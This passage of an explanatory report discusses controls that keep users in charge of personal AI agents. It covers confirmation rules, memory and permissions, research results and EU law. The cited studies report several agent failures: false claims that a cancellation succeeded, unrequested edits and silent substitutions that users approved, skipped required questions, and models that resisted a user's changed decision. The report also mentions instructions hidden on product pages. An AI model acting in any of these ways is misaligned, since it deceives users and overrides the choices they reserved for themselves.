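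Randomly giving some users a different feed would help separate these explanations, but the result depends on what the other feed is. It could show the newest posts first, put posts in random order or use a rival company's algorithm. Researchers could also pay some people to stay off the platform. Suppose a ranked feed and a newest-first feed make people equally angry, and angrier than reading a book would. An experiment that compared only the two feeds would find no difference in anger. This would show that the ranking made no difference, but not that the platform had no effect.

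Outside researchers often can't run such experiments on a company's own system without its permission. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to give it, since proof of manipulation would damage their reputation. Even if an experiment found that a feed had changed people's politics, someone would still have to judge whether the change was harmful.

They suggest asking users about this directly. Facebook could ask a man how many hours he wants to spend on it next month, and ask him afterwards whether he approves of how he has changed, though the company might prefer not to ask. If he says ten hours and spends thirty, that doesn't prove Facebook manipulated him, because he may have broken his leg and had little else to do. But he would probably want to know that he spent twenty hours more than he wanted to.

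## Which controls keep the user in charge

An agent that asks about every item keeps the user in charge but saves her little work. If it never asks, she may not find out about a mistake until the delivery arrives. Designers need a rule for when the agent should ask, and other controls for the mistakes that asking doesn't prevent.

### When an agent should ask

The agent bought the milk but asked about the beef because its rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting is greater than *c*, the loss from interrupting the user. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the agent's confidence in its prediction and *L* is the loss if it is wrong. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *L*.

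If the woman gets a non-returnable $40 box of vegetables every Tuesday and would pay $1 to avoid an interruption, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.5 per cent confident that she wants the box. In an ordinary week it is 98 per cent confident, so the expected loss from ordering is 0.02 × $40, or 80 cents, and it should go ahead. If she then mentions that she has started a job that involves a lot of travel, and the agent's confidence falls to 88 per cent, the expected loss rises to $4.80 and it should ask, even though she probably still wants the vegetables.

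This assumes that her answer is always right. If she answers correctly with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile only when (*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*. If she doesn't have her travel dates yet, for example, she may be right only 90 per cent of the time. A question would then save her 80 cents on average, which is less than the interruption costs, so the agent would do better to ask once she has the dates.

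The agent's confidence also has to be accurate. If it reports 98 per cent confidence but is right only 90 per cent of the time, the real expected loss is $4, and it will fail to ask the user when it should.

Grouping questions lowers the cost of each one. If reading one message about ten orders still costs her only $1, that is 10 cents an order, so it is worth asking about much smaller risks. But people read long lists less carefully, as with the forty-item basket approved late at night.

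The idea that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer comes from assistance games, formal models in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Her instructions, and even her decision to switch the machine off, therefore give it information about that goal. A machine that was certain of the goal would learn nothing about it from asking her or letting her stop it.

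### What the rule leaves out

The formula requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be. Nobody can sensibly put a number on deleting a user's only copies of her father's photographs, and an estimate that is ten times too low could lead the agent to go ahead. Waiting also lets the user decide later whether to keep the photographs, a choice that deletion permanently removes. A designer might reasonably require confirmation for any act that can't be undone, however confident the agent is.

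The rule also counts every question as a burden, but the woman wants to make some choices herself, such as which present to give her mother. The agent should leave those choices to her even when it is certain what she would pick.

Questions can also influence the answer. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), participants told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment. They were about 28 percentage points less likely to send the letter if the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Some of that difference may come from the extra step of replying before they got a draft. Either way, the formula would count only the small amount of time the question takes.

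### Controlling what the agent remembers

An editable profile helps with entries that are wrong or have lost their context. The woman can find the note saying "no peanuts", remember that it was for her nephew's visit, and delete it. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep records between tasks, warns that information from a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. If the agent has already written a summary saying that she cooks for someone with allergies, deleting the note won't remove the summary. A good profile editor would show her what the agent had inferred from each entry.

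Expiry dates deal with preferences that go stale without anyone noticing. The rule for when to ask can help set them. Suppose the agent is certain of a preference today and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that it will change. Its confidence after *n* months is 0.99 to the power *n*. If a question still costs $1, a $40 order needs 97.5 per cent confidence, so the agent should check with the user in the third month, when its confidence falls below that level. A $10 order needs only 90 per cent, so the agent can wait until the eleventh month.

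Permissions need expiry dates too. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored login can give an agent access long after the user meant it to end. They also found that more research deals with updating records (160 of the 435 works) than with what entitles a record to influence an action (72).

Scope limits stop a preference from spreading to tasks where it doesn't belong. Without them, a user's taste for skimming novels could lead an assistant to update a database carelessly. Ding and colleagues describe an in-car assistant that ties each preference to a declared category. They propose that an agent editing its memory may narrow a record's scope but never silently widen it.

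But fixed categories can be too narrow. If the woman herself had a peanut allergy and recorded it under groceries, an agent booking a restaurant would need to know about it. The agent could ask her whether the note also applies to restaurants, which would be worth doing even if it were nearly sure of the answer.

### How a liking for speed becomes permission

A preference can also widen gradually. Ding and colleagues give the example of a liking for fast checkout that builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation.

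The woman is on a train with a poor signal and tells her agent to order bin bags quickly. The agent notes that she likes fast checkout. She makes similar remarks over the next few weeks, and when the agent tidies its notes, it combines them into "prefers as few steps as possible". The next time it has to decide whether to confirm a purchase with her, it treats confirmation as an extra step and skips it. By autumn it has bought a $300 vacuum cleaner without asking. Each note is a plausible reading of the one before, but she never said the agent could spend her money without checking.

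Designers' categories can make this easier. *PrefIx* (2026) classifies how people like to interact with agents. Its "silent" confirmation setting describes someone who wants the agent to act without asking and cares most about speed. An agent that learns from the woman's hurry that she values speed could therefore also classify her as not wanting to confirm anything.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, found that this kind of change can happen without an attacker. They simulated everyday conversations with a personal agent and examined the notes it stored. Routine requests alone could produce notes that weakened later confirmation or encouraged the agent to act more independently. They think this happens when an agent turns a passing request into a lasting default. They scored the notes rather than later purchases, so the study doesn't show how often users would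 lose money this way.

It would be better to keep the note about speed, because she does like fast checkout, and to store permissions separately, where the agent can read them but only the user can expand them. Ding and colleagues describe a related design in which the intentions a user expresses during a session can reduce the agent's access but never expand it. Her remark on the train could then shorten the agent's messages without changing how much it may spend.

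### Confirmation by risk

Requiring confirmation only for risky steps can prevent a serious mistake without asking the user so many trivial questions that she stops reading them.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 450 people in the United States. Participants gave the researchers real personal information, including things they wouldn't want the others in the scenario to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat, either with two colleagues at a weekly meeting or with two relatives planning a trip. Software played the colleagues and relatives, mostly from a script.

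Each person was randomly assigned one of nine versions of the agent. The agent could use all of the person's information, only the part that wasn't sensitive, or none. It also needed approval for every message, for no messages, or only for messages that a separate model had flagged as containing something potentially sensitive.

People whose agent asked them to approve only risky messages scored 0.79 lower on privacy concern and 0.49 higher on trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks. People may pay more attention when they are asked less often. Those whose agent never asked didn't differ reliably from those who approved everything.

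The study took about 15 minutes per person, so it can't show whether people would still read the warnings after a month. If the detector missed something, the agent would send that message without asking, and people's sense of control would be misplaced. Limiting the agent's information had a larger effect than changing when it asked. Keeping sensitive information from the agent lowered privacy concern by 1.39 and raised trust by 0.88, compared with giving it everything. If an agent doesn't need someone's medical history to plan a trip, withholding it seems better than relying on a warning.

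An agent could ask even less often by predicting which permissions a person would give. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what they would let an imagined assistant share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other subjects. They built a model that predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

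The model was right 85.1 per cent of the time. With no record of the person's own decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and a history of one to four requests improved this by 10.8 per cent. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time, but using only those left other decisions unmade.

Even 94.4 per cent accuracy is too low for many disclosures. If asking the user costs $1, the rule lets the agent share something without asking only when a mistake would do less than about $18 of harm. Revealing a medical condition to an employer could do far more harm than that, and nobody can make the employer forget it. Participants also often allowed too much or too little, so a model that copies their decisions will repeat some of their mistakes.

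A system isn't authorized to act just because it predicts that the user would agree. It would be safer for the system to use its predictions to refuse requests the user would probably refuse, and to ask her about the rest. A wrong refusal might delay a booking, but she could correct it.

### Undo and periodic review

Undo helps with mistakes that the user discovers only after the agent has acted. It can also reduce how often the agent needs to ask, but only if the user checks what the agent has done. Suppose the woman can cancel the $40 vegetable box until Monday night, which costs her $2 in time and trouble. If she catches nine wrong orders out of ten, the average mistake costs 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $40 = $5.80. At 88 per cent confidence, the expected loss is about 70 cents, so the agent can order first and tell her afterwards. If she catches only half, the expected loss is $2.52 and the agent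 should still ask.

Many actions can't be fully undone. An agent can ask for a refund or send an apology, but it can't unsend an email that someone has read. Restoring the agent's own records to an earlier state can also cause new harm. Ding and colleagues describe agents that reword a request slightly after their records are restored, so the shop treats it as a new order and charges the user twice. Only 27 of the works they surveyed offered any way to reverse a change.

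Periodic review lets the user notice changes too gradual for the agent to ask about. Asking about a single jar of ready-made sauce would not have seemed worthwhile, but comparing January's orders with June's would show that the woman had stopped buying tomatoes. Twice a year, the agent could show her the biggest changes in her profile, the evidence for each, and which of its own substitutions preceded them. She would also need to see what the agent may now do without asking, since that list could also have grown gradually.

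### Whether agents ask at the right moments

These controls work only if agents follow them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,510 simulated bookings in areas such as travel, restaurants and housing. The simulated user set a budget, wanted the cheapest option that met her requirements, and named two personal details that the agent had to ask her before sharing. To succeed, an agent had to place the right order, stay within its authority, share nothing unnecessary and report truthfully what it had done.

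The models succeeded in 2 to 82 per cent of bookings. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question, so the tasks were feasible. A program that asked before every step also succeeded every time, but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. One that never asked succeeded in 51 per cent of bookings.

Models with higher success rates tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67), partly because some of the weakest models kept repeating themselves until they ran out of steps. The better models also asked more of the questions that the user's rules required. Across all models, the share of required questions asked ranged from 6 to 82 per cent.

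The most common breach was skipping a required question. In 22 per cent of bookings with no added complication, agents shared a detail that the user wanted to be asked about first. The service nearly always needed the detail, so she would have agreed, but she had reserved that decision for herself. When an agent's memory recorded that she was undecided and wanted to be asked, it asked only 46 per cent of the time.

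Outdated preferences caused less trouble. When an old entry conflicted with a newer one, the share of bookings that broke the current requirement rose from 19 to 21 per cent, a difference that could be chance. This test was easier than HorizonBench because the newer entry had a date and stated the preference outright.

Agents were also much more likely to share unnecessary details when a form asked for them. Adding two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need raised the share of bookings with such a disclosure from 2.4 to 58 per cent. Sponsored listings barely affected what the agents booked.

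When Liu gave two of the models general advice to ask when unsure, they improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance. A checklist of the user's rules raised success by nine points for one model and five for the other.

A specific instruction worked much better when the task was to cancel a subscription. The simulated company tried to keep the customer by offering a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, they accepted 168 offers, and three models accounted for nearly all of them. It seems safer to tell an agent what to refuse than to expect it to infer this from a request to cancel.

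Of the 440 attempts that failed to cancel, 184 ended with the agent telling the user it had succeeded. A user who checked only the agent's report would keep paying, so a periodic review should also include receipts and bank statements.

Liu's simulated user always answered correctly and never tired of questions, and Liu didn't test any closed models. The results are therefore better evidence of where agents go wrong than of how often a commercial product would.

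### Letting users change direction

A user should also be able to depart from what her agent remembers without arguing with it. Yang had six models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for an email or announcement that went against the direction of the discussion. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models always wrote the text when they got the same requests with no earlier conversation, so the earlier discussion seems to have caused the resistance.

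Even when the models wrote the text, 71 of 197 emails and announcements contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, most of which softened the message.

Yang then studied how such behaviour affects people, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. In the scenario, participants had put $10,000 into a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, the participants chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

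| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether to give its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
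| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The last row is the most worrying. Participants had to approve the letter before it went out, yet three quarters approved one that didn't do what they had asked. They also didn't rate this assistant as questioning their decision any more than the assistant that obeyed.

Some of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter may have noticed the change and liked it. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so the answers can't show whether they changed their minds before sending it or came to prefer a suspension afterwards. Many participants were also unsure about cancelling, since 43.3 per cent of those with the obedient assistant ended up preferring a suspension. No real money was at stake, and participants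 couldn't edit the letter.

An approval button gives little protection if the user doesn't notice what she is approving. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose, outside the document, any important departure from the request and get separate approval for it. If a user asks for tomatoes and the agent has put sauce in the basket, it should tell her so above the list instead of leaving her to find the sauce among the other items.

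An assistant should sometimes follow a user's earlier instruction over a later one. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had authorised the refusal in advance, as Alice did with her rule about fast food, but the models in Yang's tests had no such instruction.

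### The law in December 2026

Three EU laws in force cover parts of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies may still make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with her requires it, or if another law allows it. When they rely on consent or a contract, she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

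A typical case is a bank whose software refuses someone a loan. An unwanted box of vegetables is too minor to count. An agent that turned down a flat on a user's behalf might come closer, but the user may well have given explicit consent when setting it up. The GDPR could also change. *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, said the Commission was revisiting it.

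The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. That option lets people leave a personalised feed without letting them correct the profile behind it. Switching off profiling would also be a poor remedy for a personal agent, which is useful mainly because it uses information about its user.

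The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban can apply even if a system distorts behaviour unintentionally. But the requirement of significant harm would probably exclude the ready-made sauce and the chatbot that talked people into sponsored novels.

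A fourth law, the Digital Fairness Act, would deal with shopping agents directly. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and as of 4 December it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timetable. If the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The three existing laws would prevail wherever the new Act conflicts with them, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

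Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers software that makes contracts for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a user would have to choose, when she first uses an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none. The criteria could include a maximum price, and she could change her choice at any time. She would have to make the choice expressly, so an agent would seem to break the rule if it inferred that she no longer wanted to confirm purchases because she was in a hurry.

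Even if she had chosen to confirm nothing, the agent would have to tell her and get her confirmation if its provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest with the seller. Muse might therefore have to ask about every purchase that earned Meta a commission. This would give companies a reason to charge a subscription for agents instead of taking commissions. But if they kept the commissions, users could face so many disclosures that they stopped reading them.

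William Fry also points out several gaps. The ban on deceptive interfaces protects consumers but doesn't mention sellers who deceive the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. Financial services fall outside Article 26, although a mistake with a pension could cost someone far more than one with groceries. And the proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so who pays when an agent misreads an instruction would depend on which of 27 legal systems applies.
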